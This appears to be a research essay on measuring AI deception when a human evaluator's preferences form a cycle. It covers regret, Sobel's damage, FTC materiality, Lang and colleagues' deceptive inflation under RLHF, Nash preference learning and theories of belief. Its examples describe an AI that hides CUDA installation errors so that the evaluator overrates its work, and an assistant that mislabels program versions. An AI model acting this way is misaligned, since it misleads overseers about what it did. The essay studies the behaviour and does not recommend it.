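Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem strange to equate deception with lower rewards. They argue that their regret measure can handle white lies and misleading truths if researchers choose the reward carefully. The reward can represent the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, her success at the task, or both. If it represents only accuracy, regret becomes a belief-based measure. They leave open whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that matter for her task.

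### How people rate deceptive conversations

To find out which version best matches people's judgments, the researchers showed 50 participants ten examples of each of three situations: a buyer and a seller bargaining over a house, a patient consulting a nutritionist, and two colleagues making small talk. Participants rated how deceptive each interaction was from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings in total. The table shows how these ratings correlate with three measures: regret based on the task, regret based on the listener's beliefs, and a combination of the two that the researchers fitted by regression.

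| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Belief regret matched the ratings better than task regret in all three situations, and a combination of the two matched them best. This suggests that people consider both what the listener comes to believe and what happens to her.

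The evidence for the second part is modest. Adding task regret to belief regret raised the correlation by only 0.03 for housing, 0.12 for nutrition and 0.11 for small talk. Adding a measure to a regression can't worsen its fit to the ratings used to estimate it, and the paper does not report testing the combination on new ratings. The combined measure still leaves about half of the variation unexplained in the housing ratings, and more than three quarters in the nutrition and small talk ratings.

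The study cannot show how people would judge the deception of someone with incoherent preferences, because the researchers gave each listener a coherent reward function. That function always determined how much better or worse off the conversation had left her, so participants never had to judge a listener who gained according to some of her preferences and lost according to others.

The 2025 study of belief misalignment doesn't settle the matter either. The measure that came a close second there tracked how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction. Abdulhai and colleagues call it "deceptive regret", after the 2024 paper, but it leaves out the listener's reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a measure based on that reward would have done better than either of the top two.

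### Gains and losses in a preference cycle

In the running example, the evaluator prefers version c to version a, but she also prefers a to b and b to c. Whether she is worse off with c than with a therefore depends on whether we compare them directly or through b.

To calculate her regret, we need a number for how good each version is. Suppose her choices follow the formula that developers use to fit reward models, with β = 1. A 70% preference then corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. No reward function fits all three of her comparisons, so her regret depends on which ones we use. If we use her direct choices between a and c, c is 0.85 above a, so her regret is −0.85 and the assistant is altruistic. If we use her other choices, a is 0.85 above b and b is 0.85 above c, so her regret is about 1.7 and the assistant is deceptive.

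Damage has a different problem when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the evaluator must choose one of the three versions, and the assistant can lead her to any of them by what it tells her. Sobel shows that a sender with finitely many options can always avoid damage, because at least one option gives the receiver the highest utility available. There is no such option here, because the evaluator prefers b to c, a to b, and c to a. Whichever version she ends up with, another message would have led her to one she prefers. Judged by direct comparison, every message is damaging, including an honest one, so damage cannot distinguish an assistant that lies to her from one that tells her the truth.

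Skyrms's account requires knowing what the evaluator would have done with full information. If she can choose only between b and c, she would usually take b, so leading her to c is a loss judged by her preference between the two. If she can choose among all three, her preferences between pairs don't determine which she would take, so her loss has no clear baseline. The account also needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The male in the mating game chooses the beach because a guaranteed 8 is worth more to him than an even chance of 10 or nothing, and a ranking alone would not show this.

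Adding up smaller gains doesn't help identify a worse choice. An assistant could persuade the evaluator to exchange a for c, then c for b, then b for a. She would prefer each new program to the one it replaced, but finish with the program she started with.

The three accounts give no reason to count the direct comparison and ignore the longer path, because they assume coherent preferences, for which the two paths always agree. They still give a clear answer when every path agrees, as when the assistant gives her a program that deletes her files instead of any of the three versions.

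### Claims that affect a choice

US consumer law connects deception with choice without requiring consumers to rank their options consistently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. The FTC (2016) restated this test in an enforcement policy.

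The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and those about health, safety or cost. In other cases it may require evidence of materiality, such as a consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. The requirement that consumers act reasonably concerns how they interpret a claim. For example, an advertiser is not liable just because a few people think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The test does not require consumers' preferences to be consistent.

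The false label in the running example is material by this standard. If the evaluator can swap her program for b, she is much more likely to keep her program when she thinks it is a than when she knows it is c. We can establish that the label affects her choice without deciding whether a is better for her than c.

The FTC says deception must be to the consumer's detriment, but it treats consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, and it calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". This is reasonable for a coherent consumer who would otherwise have known all the relevant facts. Without the deception, she would have chosen the option she ranks highest, so a different choice cannot be better for her and will usually be worse. When deception changes the choice of an evaluator with cyclic preferences, there may be no clear answer to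 whether she is worse off.

A false statement can be material without being damaging, even when a person's preferences are coherent. The false shutdown time is material because it changes when the evaluator saves her work, but it is not damaging because it leaves her better off. Sobel, however, writes that his notion of damage captures all three of the FTC's conditions, including materiality.

Materiality is not sufficient for deception. If an evaluator's preferences depend on how options are described, the wording of a test summary can affect whether she accepts a patch. But the wording does not give her a false belief, so it does not meet the FTC's separate requirement that a claim be likely to mislead. Materiality is more useful as an addition to a belief-based account, where it separates falsehoods that affect what she does from trivial ones, such as a misstatement of the minute when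 the assistant saved a file.

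## Overestimated reward when no reward function fits the feedback

Regret and damage depend on what the evaluator does after an AI misleads her. Lang and colleagues instead measure how far she overestimates what the AI has achieved. In their model, she sees only part of what happens, such as a log of the commands the AI ran. When she compares two logs, she tends to pick the one with the higher expected return, given her beliefs about what the AI did.

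The return function G gives the value of what actually happened. The apparent return, G_obs, is the value she expects after seeing the observations those events produce. She can err in two directions:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ is the underestimation error.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so developers who use it fit the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G, and train the AI to do work that looks good to her. Lang and colleagues compare the resulting policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower. Such an AI gives up too much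 to show the evaluator its good work, like a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose RLHF favours a policy that is not the best by G, and does not favour the policy that is best by G. Then the policy it favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy by G.

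The proof uses the identity G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any course of events. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher average apparent return (G_obs) than the best policy but a lower average true return (G), so its average gap between the two is larger. It must therefore have either a higher average E⁺ than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average E⁻, which is overjustification.

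The theorem places no condition on how the evaluator forms her beliefs, but it assumes that she has a fixed return function, that her choices follow the logistic formula applied to her expected returns, and that developers have unlimited comparisons.

### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The return is 1 if the AI stops after installing the driver and 11 if it installs both. If the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 when the log shows the error. It is −5 when the AI has suppressed error messages, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

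Suppose that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped after the driver and that it hid a failure. She therefore expects a return of (1 − 5)/2 = −2. This is worse than stopping, but it is better than the −4 she assigns to a failure she can see. The formulas in the paper give these averages:

| What the AI does after installing the driver | True return | Apparent return | E⁺ |
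|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy leaves errors visible, but RLHF favours a policy that hides them. The evaluator overestimates the return by 3 after each hidden failure, which happens half the time, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. Lang and colleagues simulated the training ten times with an artificial evaluator, and the AI learned to hide errors every time. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly did not help in this case, because her choices still fit more than one return function.

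RLHF favours hiding errors only if the evaluator isn't too suspicious. With these values, she must give a hidden failure a probability below 5/6. If she is more suspicious, the AI may overjustify instead. For example, suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and she gives a hidden failure a probability of 90%. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but she estimates its return at −4.4. RLHF then favours trying CUDA with errors visible, for an average return of −2.5, because she can see that the AI has hidden nothing.

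### A false belief measured in units of reward

Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which concerns false beliefs. But they measure the error those beliefs cause in units of G, which represents the evaluator's preferences. Because their account combines belief and preference, it can give a different answer from one based only on beliefs.

When CUDA installs successfully, for instance, the log looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. The evaluator may be wrong about which happened, but both outcomes have a return of 11, so her overestimation error is zero. Conversely, an evaluator who assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure has no outright false belief, but she overestimates the return whenever one has occurred.

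An evaluator can also overestimate an outcome when the AI has made the best available choice. In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator cannot tell a good outcome from an even better one, so she overrates the good one when she gets it. The AI could have tried for the better outcome, but the attempt would probably have ended badly.

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function. They suggest that this is reasonable when a written document, such as a company's specification for its model, guides her choices. They briefly relax their assumption about how she chooses, and give an example in which no pattern of answers from her would lead RLHF to the best policy. A fixed reward function still determines which policy is best in that example.

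### Fitting a reward function to a cycle

The running example shows what happens to E⁺ without this assumption. Lang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their definitions are easy to apply once developers have fitted a reward function.

Each preference in the evaluator's cycle has log-odds of about 0.85, where the log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice. If a reward function fitted her choices, with β = 1, the log-odds of choosing a over b would equal G(a) − G(b), and the differences in return would cancel around the cycle:

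[G(a) − G(b)] + [G(b) − G(c)] + [G(c) − G(a)] = 0.

Her log-odds add up to about 2.54 instead.

Developers can still find the reward function that best fits the feedback. If they have equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, this function gives a, b and c the same value and predicts that the evaluator will choose each version in a pair half the time. When the assistant passes off c as a, E⁺ = G(a) − G(c) = 0. The evaluator has a false belief about which program she received, but by this measure she has not overestimated anything, so the assistant's behavior cannot count as deceptive inflation.

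Whether the three programs are equally good for her on balance depends on which comparisons developers happen to collect, which is a problem for anyone who defends this result by saying that they are equally good. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on the distribution of outputs used to train it, because it scores each output by implicitly comparing it with the others. The table shows this effect in the running example, with the evaluator's preferences and false belief kept the same in every row.

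| Comparisons that developers collect | Fitted value of a minus c | E⁺ when c passes for a |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0 |
| a with b and b with c, each twice as often as c with a | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only a with b and b with c | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Only c with a | −0.85 | 0 |

If her choices followed the logistic formula exactly, the selection of pairs would not matter in this way. With enough data, any set of comparisons that connected a to c would give the same difference between them.

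The proof of Theorem 4.5 still works if we replace G with a fitted reward function, because the proof uses only arithmetic. But we can't use the theorem to learn anything about the evenly sampled cycle, where all policies that deliver one of the three versions are equally good by the fitted values, so RLHF cannot favour a worse one.

### Separating the consistent and cyclic parts

When a cycle is uneven, the fitted values may differ even if developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair. Suppose the evaluator chooses a over b about 82% of the time, b over c about 71% and c over a about 57% (log-odds of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3).

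Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, for dividing such preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in cycles. It gives each option a score, choosing the scores so that the differences between them fit the observed preferences with the smallest sum of squared errors, where each pair is weighted by its number of comparisons. The cyclic part is whatever the scores cannot explain.

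When people have compared each pair of three options equally often, the cyclic part is the same for every pair. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.7, so each pair's cyclic part is 2.7/3 = 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from each pair's log-odds around the cycle leaves the consistent part.

| Preference | Log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| b over c | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
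| c over a | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

The consistent parts add up to zero, so scores can represent them. If we set the average score to zero, a scores 0.4 and b and c each score −0.2.

Passing off c as a now gives E⁺ = 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. By this measure, the evaluator thinks her program is better than it is. Yet if she knew which program was which and chose between a and c, she would take c slightly more often. The fitted reward is higher for a than for c because she prefers a to b much more strongly than she prefers c to a. The size of the overestimate also depends on the fitting method. The logistic method that developers normally use for reward models gives about 0.52 instead of 0.6.

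Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability" based on the size of the cyclic part. If that part is large, they say, the data may not support any reasonable overall ranking. In the uneven cycle, the cyclic part accounts for 2.43 of the total squared log-odds of 3.15, or 77%. The overestimate of 0.6 therefore relies on a ranking that explains only 23% of the variation in her preferences.

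The problem resembles exchanging goods. If someone trades one good for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first, and ends up with more or less than she started with, no set of prices matches the exchange rates. The same can happen around longer loops. If nobody has compared some of the pairs, preferences can be consistent around every loop of three options but still form a cycle of six.

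A large cyclic part among some options need not make the whole ranking unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine food critics who have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, suppose the evaluator in the original example also compares a, b and c with a program that deletes her files, and chooses each of them over it 95% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards for a, b and c are equal and about 2.94 higher than the reward for the destructive program. The cyclic part now accounts for less than 8% of the squared log-odds.

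If the assistant passes off the destructive program as a, E⁺ is therefore 2.94. Developers could change this figure by collecting different comparisons, but they could not eliminate the overestimate. Even with the comparisons most favourable to the destructive program, the same least-squares method would place it about 1.25 below a. E⁺ can thus detect serious deception despite the cycle, but it is unreliable for swaps within it.

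### Training without a reward function

Developers can also avoid fitting a reward function. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts the probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Because the model doesn't give each output a single score, it can represent cyclic preferences. With enough data, its predictions don't depend on how often developers sampled each pair.

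They then train the AI towards a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the running example, an assistant that always delivers the same version loses 70% of comparisons to an assistant that always delivers the version she prefers over that one. The equilibrium is to deliver each version a third of the time.

The two methods can lead to quite different behaviour. In the uneven cycle, an assistant trained on the fitted rewards would always deliver a. An assistant following the Nash equilibrium would deliver c about 53% of the time, a 35% and b 12%, even though HodgeRank gives c the joint lowest score. These percentages ignore the penalty that developers usually add to keep a model close to its starting point.

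Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred one of their models to an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that this does not show their method is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

Later papers keep the same basic approach. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) present other algorithms for finding the equilibrium when preferences are intransitive. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), a reward function appears only in the special case where preferences follow the logistic formula. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

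E⁺ has no direct equivalent in these methods, because it requires a value for what the evaluator received and a value for what she thinks she received. The closest substitute is how often each would win against some comparison policy π. If the assistant passes off c as a, the overestimate relative to π is

max(0, P(a ≻ π) − P(c ≻ π)),

where P(a ≻ π) is the probability that she prefers a to an output from π.

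The overestimate depends on π. In the original cycle, if π always delivers b, a wins 70% of the time and c wins 30%, so the overestimate is 0.4. If π always delivers a or always c, the overestimate is zero.

Using the Nash equilibrium as π makes the measure useless within a cycle, though it may seem a less arbitrary choice. Every output that the equilibrium policy sometimes delivers wins exactly half the time against that policy, so passing one off as another never produces an overestimate. This is true even in the uneven cycle, where the fitted rewards gave an overestimate of 0.6. The measure still detects the destructive program, which wins only 5% of the time against the equilibrium policy, so passing it off as *a* gives an overestimate of 0.45.

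Even without a reward function, if the evaluator compares outputs by their labels and believes them, the preference model learns from choices she made under a false belief. Labelling *c* as *a* can therefore still help an AI beat a rival that delivers *b*, even though a reward model fitted to the same preferences might give *a* and *c* equal scores.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, predicting the log-odds of a preference by adding a difference in reward to a separate cyclic term. They argue that this handles cases that an earlier cyclic model could not always represent, such as an option that beats every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, they report gains over both that model and the standard logistic one, including a 1.23% improvement with a small language model, Gemma-2B-it. This is only modest evidence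 that the cyclic term captures real cycles in people's preferences, because a more flexible model might predict choices better for other reasons.

Their model gives each output a reward, so one could define E⁺ using the reward alone. If the model separated the reward from the cyclic term exactly and gave the three versions equal weight, E⁺ would be the same as with HodgeRank, zero for the even cycle and 0.6 for the uneven one. But this definition would leave out the cyclic term, which is the part of her preferences that leads her to choose c over a.

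## Whether an evaluator with incoherent preferences still has definite beliefs

Belief-based accounts of deception don't require a reward function, so the false label can count as deception no matter how developers fit one to the evaluator's feedback. But these accounts do require the evaluator to have a definite belief that her program is version a. Some philosophers argue that we can identify a person's beliefs only together with her preferences. If so, an evaluator with no definite preferences might have no definite beliefs either.

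Suppose the evaluator keeps her program when the assistant offers to swap it for b. She may think it is a and prefer a to b. Or she may think it is c and choose c over b, as she does 30% of the time. Her choice alone doesn't show which program she thinks she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a similar example. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she doesn't want to get wet and thinks the umbrella will keep her dry.

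The challenge to belief-based accounts can be put as an argument:

1. What a person believes depends on which combination of beliefs and preferences makes the best sense of her behaviour.
2. If her preferences are incoherent, no single combination makes the best sense of it.
3. If equally good combinations disagree about whether she believes something, there is no fact about whether she believes it.
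4. So an evaluator with incoherent preferences may have no definite belief about which program she has, and therefore no false one.

### Interpreting an incoherent evaluator

Premises 1 and 3 come from interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to behave in ways that attributing the belief helps to explain or predict. In what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer attributes beliefs and desires to someone and predicts that she will act rationally on them. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming reveals a pattern in what she does. For Dennett, having the belief is just fitting such a pattern. Donald Davidson imagines trying to understand someone who speaks an unfamiliar language, which requires attributing beliefs and desires that make sense of what she says. Both philosophers accept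 that incompatible interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

Premise 2 needs more support than this. Dennett requires an interpretation to be only substantially accurate, so an observer can still find a pattern despite a few irrational choices. Interpretations that disagree about what the evaluator wants may also agree about what she believes. One observer might say she ranks a above b above c but often slips when comparing a with c. Another might say she goes by clarity unless the speeds differ by more than one point. Both would say she thinks her program is a, since she keeps it more often when offered b than she would if she thought it was c.

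On the second interpretation, her beliefs about speed and clarity even explain why her preferences form a cycle. An observer who refused to attribute those beliefs to her could not explain the cycle this way.

Interpretationists also disagree about what evidence an interpretation has to fit. Thormann reports that David Chalmers distinguishes views that rely only on behaviour, such as Davidson's and Dennett's, from David Lewis's view, which can use any physical fact about a person. On Lewis's view, two interpretations could fit all of a person's choices equally well and still differ in how well they fit what happens in her brain.

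### Deriving probabilities from preferences

A more mathematical version of the challenge comes from attempts to measure belief. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed that a person's bets reveal her degrees of belief. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains how. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the evaluator's program is version a. She names a price for it, and someone else then decides whether she must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If she is 80% confident that the program is a but names $60, she may have to sell the ticket for $20 less than she thinks it is worth. If she names $90, she may have to buy it for $10 more than she thinks it is worth. Her safest price is $80, which reveals her probability of 0.8.

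This method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Leonard Savage removed the assumption in 1954 by deriving probabilities and utilities together. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, as a bet assigns a payoff to every possible result of a race. His first axiom requires a person's preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. If they satisfy this and his other axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that she prefers act f to act g if and only if

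E[u(f(s))] > E[u(g(s))].

Here s is the state of the world, and E is the average over states, weighted by p.

The evaluator's preferences have no expected-utility representation, because expected utilities are numbers and numbers can't be ordered in a cycle. The single cycle among a, b and c is enough to rule one out, even if all her other preferences are orderly, because Savage's acts include receiving each of these options for certain.

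But the theorem applies only to people who satisfy its axioms. To conclude that the evaluator has no definite beliefs, we would also have to assume that people have degrees of belief only when the theorem assigns them. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue against this kind of assumption. They cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals as evidence that people habitually violate transitivity. If we defined degrees of belief as the probabilities that the theorem assigns, ordinary people would often have none.

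Meacham and Weisberg also argue that satisfying the axioms isn't enough to show what someone believes. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. Suppose Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and values but kept his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities as before, but they would no longer describe his beliefs. Zynda (2000) argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that, unless we assume the expected utility framework, preferences that fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

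An evaluator can still have definite beliefs when her choices don't reveal them, just as someone who keeps jumping on a bathroom scale still has a weight even though the scale gives no steady reading. Interpretation has to start from some evidence, and a person's choices are arguably better evidence than a guess about her inner life. This is a reason to measure beliefs through choices, but it doesn't show that beliefs disappear when the measurement fails.

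### Probabilities without transitivity

Savage's theorem is not the only way to derive probabilities from preferences. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, replaced the utility function with a function φ that compares two outcomes directly. If φ(x, y) is positive, the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) is always its negative. Under their axioms, there is a probability measure π such that she prefers f to g if and only if

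∫ φ(f(s), g(s)) dπ(s) > 0.

The evaluator compares what the two acts give her in each state and weights each comparison, φ(x, y), by the probability of that state. The standard theory is the special case where φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Without that restriction, φ can be cyclic. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives the same kind of representation in Savage's framework by weakening his ordering axiom and adding as an axiom a condition he had derived.

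In the running example, we can treat the evaluator's majority choices as her preferences and set φ(a, b) = φ(b, c) = φ(c, a) = 1. Suppose she gives probability p to her program being a and 1 − p to its being c. If she can swap it for b, she prefers to keep it when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 > 0,

that is, when she thinks a is more likely than c. Her choice reveals which version she considers more likely, although her preferences form a cycle. This answers the claim that probabilities make sense only for people with transitive preferences. The new axioms are still substantial, though, and an evaluator can violate those too.

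### State-dependent utility

Even coherent preferences determine a person's probabilities only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. But Pawitan and Lee point out that the value of money to someone can depend on her health. Economists call utility that varies in this way state-dependent.

The table shows two interpretations of an evaluator choosing among bets on whether her program is a or c. The last two columns give the probability of each state times the value of a dollar in that state.

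| Probability of a | Value of $1 if a | Value of $1 if c | Weight on $1 if a | Weight on $1 if c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The weights are the same in both rows, so the two interpretations predict the same choice between any two bets. Savage's axioms apply only to her preferences, so they cannot distinguish the interpretations. The theorem gives 0.8 because it uses a utility function that assigns each prize the same value in both states.

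*Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. Writing 80 out of 100 instead of 0.8 only changes the notation, but the rows of the table seem to describe different minds, since in the first the evaluator thinks her program is probably a, and in the second she has no idea.

Certainty raises the same problem. Savage calls an event null if it makes no difference to someone's preferences among acts. Pawitan and Lee give the example of a person who doesn't care what happens to his wealth after he dies. For him, all life-threatening events are null, though he knows they could happen. If the evaluator ignores what a bet pays when her program is c, she may be certain that it isn't c, or she may not care about money if it is.

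This difficulty undermines premise 1 rather than supporting the conclusion. If beliefs depended on preferences alone, coherent evaluators would often lack definite degrees of belief too, so incoherence would not be the source of the problem. If other facts help determine beliefs, they can do so for incoherent evaluators as well. One such fact might be that $10 buys the same things whichever program the evaluator has.

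### Bets on which program she has

The evaluator's preferences among three programs are cyclic, but she can bet on which one she has without choosing among them. Suppose she can choose between winning $10 if her program is a and winning $10 if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. If she prefers the first bet when 79 of the balls are red and the second when 81 are, her probability that the program is a is about 0.8. She keeps the same program whichever bet she takes, so her preferences among a, b and c don't affect which bet she prefers. Savage's theorem applies to such bets on their own, as long as her preferences among them satisfy his axioms.

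Bets like these are also less likely to produce the incoherence that Tversky, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, found in their experiments. Their participants had to weigh a larger prize against a better chance of winning, but when every bet has the same prize, only the chance matters. The evaluator may not care about a difference of one or two balls, which would leave her probability slightly vague, but she would have no obvious reason to form circular preferences.

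The price an evaluator puts on a betting ticket, which Ramsey and de Finetti used to measure belief, is less reliable if she is prone to preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students tended to ask high prices for long shots they didn't choose, so her price for a ticket might imply a higher probability than her choices do. Pawitan and Lee note that people may also feel differently about a chance of winning $100 and a chance of losing it, even when the price compensates for the difference. If her prices and choices disagree, the cause could therefore be how she sets prices rather than an indefinite belief.

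Frame-dependent preferences can cause more serious trouble. An evaluator might bet heavily that a patch "passes at least 95 of 100 tests" but refuse to bet that it "fails at most 5 of 100 tests", even though both bets are on the same fact for the same prize. If she did this consistently, we could not tell from her bets alone how confident she was that the patch worked. We could still tell from them that she had a definite belief about which patch she was looking at.

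### Beliefs without choices

Beliefs affect more than what people choose. On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to tend to act and react as a believer would. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will tend to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to be surprised if she finds none there.

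An evaluator who thinks she has version a will say so if asked. She will predict that her program is slow and easy to read, and she will be surprised when it turns out to be fast and hard to read. The program runs faster than she expected whether she likes speed, dislikes it or has cyclic preferences that involve it.

What people say they believe depends partly on their preferences, because people sometimes hide what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who privately believes that Stalin's purges are wrong. But to trust the evaluator's answer about her program, we only need to assume that she wants to answer truthfully, and that preference can be stable even if her preferences among programs are not.

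Representationalists reject premise 1. They hold that a person believes something when her mind contains a representation of it that plays the right role in her thinking. This view does not rely on representation theorems, which are what Meacham and Weisberg mean by "representationalism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept the representationalist view. If the evaluator has stored "my program is version a" and uses it to answer questions and make plans, she believes it. She needs some goals to make plans, but not a single ranking of everything she might want.

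*How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) argues that representationalism can account for degrees of belief by appealing to a person's dispositions to form representations and attitudes towards them. Representationalism may seem less suited to such beliefs because a representation is either stored or it isn't. Degrees of belief matter for measures such as belief misalignment, which require a probability for each fact.

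### Incoherence that reaches beliefs

Behavioural definitions of belief, such as Ward and colleagues', require only that an agent act in a stable pattern. An evaluator whose preferences form a cycle can still do this, but some other kinds of incoherence would prevent it.

An evaluator might always choose the option at the top of the screen, keeping her program if "keep" comes first and swapping it if "swap" comes first, whatever the assistant has told her about it. She bets the same way. She says yes when asked whether her program is version a, and also when asked whether it is version c. She is not surprised if it runs fast or if it runs slowly. Nothing she does or feels depends on which version she has been told she has.

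For this evaluator, the challenge succeeds. She has no belief about the version on Ward and colleagues' definition, and attributing one would not help an interpretationist predict anything. Nor does she have one on Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism. Even if the label is stored somewhere in her mind, as a representationalist might say, Fodor would count it as a belief only if it were available for such purposes as drawing inferences and deciding how to achieve goals, and it is not. If an assistant told her c was a, it would have tried to deceive her and failed.

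A lack of visible patterns in an evaluator's behaviour is not enough to establish that she lacks beliefs. A recently paralysed person can have many beliefs that she cannot act on, and she can still draw conclusions from them and feel surprise. The evaluator who follows the order on the screen lacks these inner reactions as well. Such an evaluator would find it hard to evaluate programs at all, because comparing two programs normally requires beliefs about what they do. Many of Ghafouri and colleagues' raters may have had no real opinion about whether a response was harmful, but they could still have had definite beliefs about what it said.

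Less extreme incoherence might leave it definite what an evaluator believes but not how strongly she believes it. Suppose she begins by giving each version a probability of 1/3. The assistant then tells her that c is a, and everything she does and says afterwards fits any probability for a between 0.6 and 0.9, with the rest on c. Her belief misalignment after this one message is 2P(a) − 4/3, which ranges from about −0.13 to 0.47. She would definitely think a more likely than c, but there would be no fact about whether the message had left her further from the truth than before. On Sobel's definition, the message would still be deceptive at every probability in that range, provided she would have trusted "it is c" just as much, because the honest message would have left her closer to the truth.

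## Preference-based tests that do not need one consistent ranking

An evaluator with cyclic preferences can usually still have definite beliefs, so belief-based accounts can apply to her. Preference-based accounts are harder to apply. Regret and overestimated reward require a number for each program, and damage requires a best choice, but her preferences among a, b and c provide neither. Those preferences might still show that a false statement has harmed her if there is a test that doesn't require fitting them all into one ranking.

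### Choosing with the facts

An informed comparison is the choice an evaluator makes between two options when she knows the relevant facts about both. To test for deception, we compare what she chose under a false belief with what she would have chosen if she had known the facts. If she would have taken the other option, the false belief led her to a worse choice by her own standards.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator can swap her program for b. She would usually swap if she knew her program was c, but she usually keeps it when she thinks it is a. By this test, the false label often leads her to a worse choice. The test works despite her cycle because it uses only her preference between b and c.

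If the assistant would otherwise have delivered a, the test usually finds no harm, because she tends to pick c over a. That result is reasonable when we know what the alternative was. But if the assistant could have delivered any of the three, her informed comparisons form a cycle, as they did with damage.

Informed comparison is a stricter test than the FTC's requirement that a claim be material. A claim can be material even if it changes the evaluator's choice for the better, as the false shutdown time did. If she knew that she always saves ten minutes late, and compared keeping her work with losing it, she would choose to keep it, so the false time did her no harm by this test.

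This test fails when the evaluator's informed choices depend on wording. The evaluator who accepts a patch that "passes 95 of 100 tests" but rejects one that "fails 5 of 100 tests" knows the facts in both cases. Anyone who tells her the truth has to choose a wording, and that wording can determine whether she accepts the patch.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment from 1990 that shows how large such effects can be. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then decided whether to sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, but the median value put on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. More information would not have closed this gap, because the students already knew what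 they could take home. The experiment doesn't show which value, if either, was mistaken.

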